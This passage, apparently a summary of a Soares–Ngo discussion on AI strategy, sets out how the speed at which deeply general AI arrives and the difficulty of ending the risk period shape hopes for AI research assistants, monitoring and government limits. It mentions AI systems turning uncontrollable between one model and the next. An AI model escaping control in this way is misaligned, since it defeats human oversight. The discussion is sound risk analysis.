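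The cruxes divide the candidates much as the table does. If deep generality arrives slowly, AI scientists, plan-writers and research assistants stay useful for a long time before they become lethal. If it arrives suddenly, they may go from inadequate to uncontrollable between one model and the next. The hopes for monitoring and persuasion depend much more on how hard it is to end the risk period than on how fast generality arrives. If good evidence would persuade governments to agree to strict limits, they could act whether AI was improving smoothly or in jumps.

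The answers also affect each other. If deeply general AI arrives slowly, political efforts have more time to succeed. If the risk period is easy to end, people can be made safe without AI first having to become deeply general. Soares thought they might pursue the question about deep generality in a separate discussion of timelines. He suspected that progress on the question about ending the risk period would have to wait until Ngo had thought more about governance. Ngo said that developing concrete governance plans was in some sense his full-time job, but that he was still well behind people who had worked on governance for longer. He expected it to be quite a long time before he had plans he was excited about.
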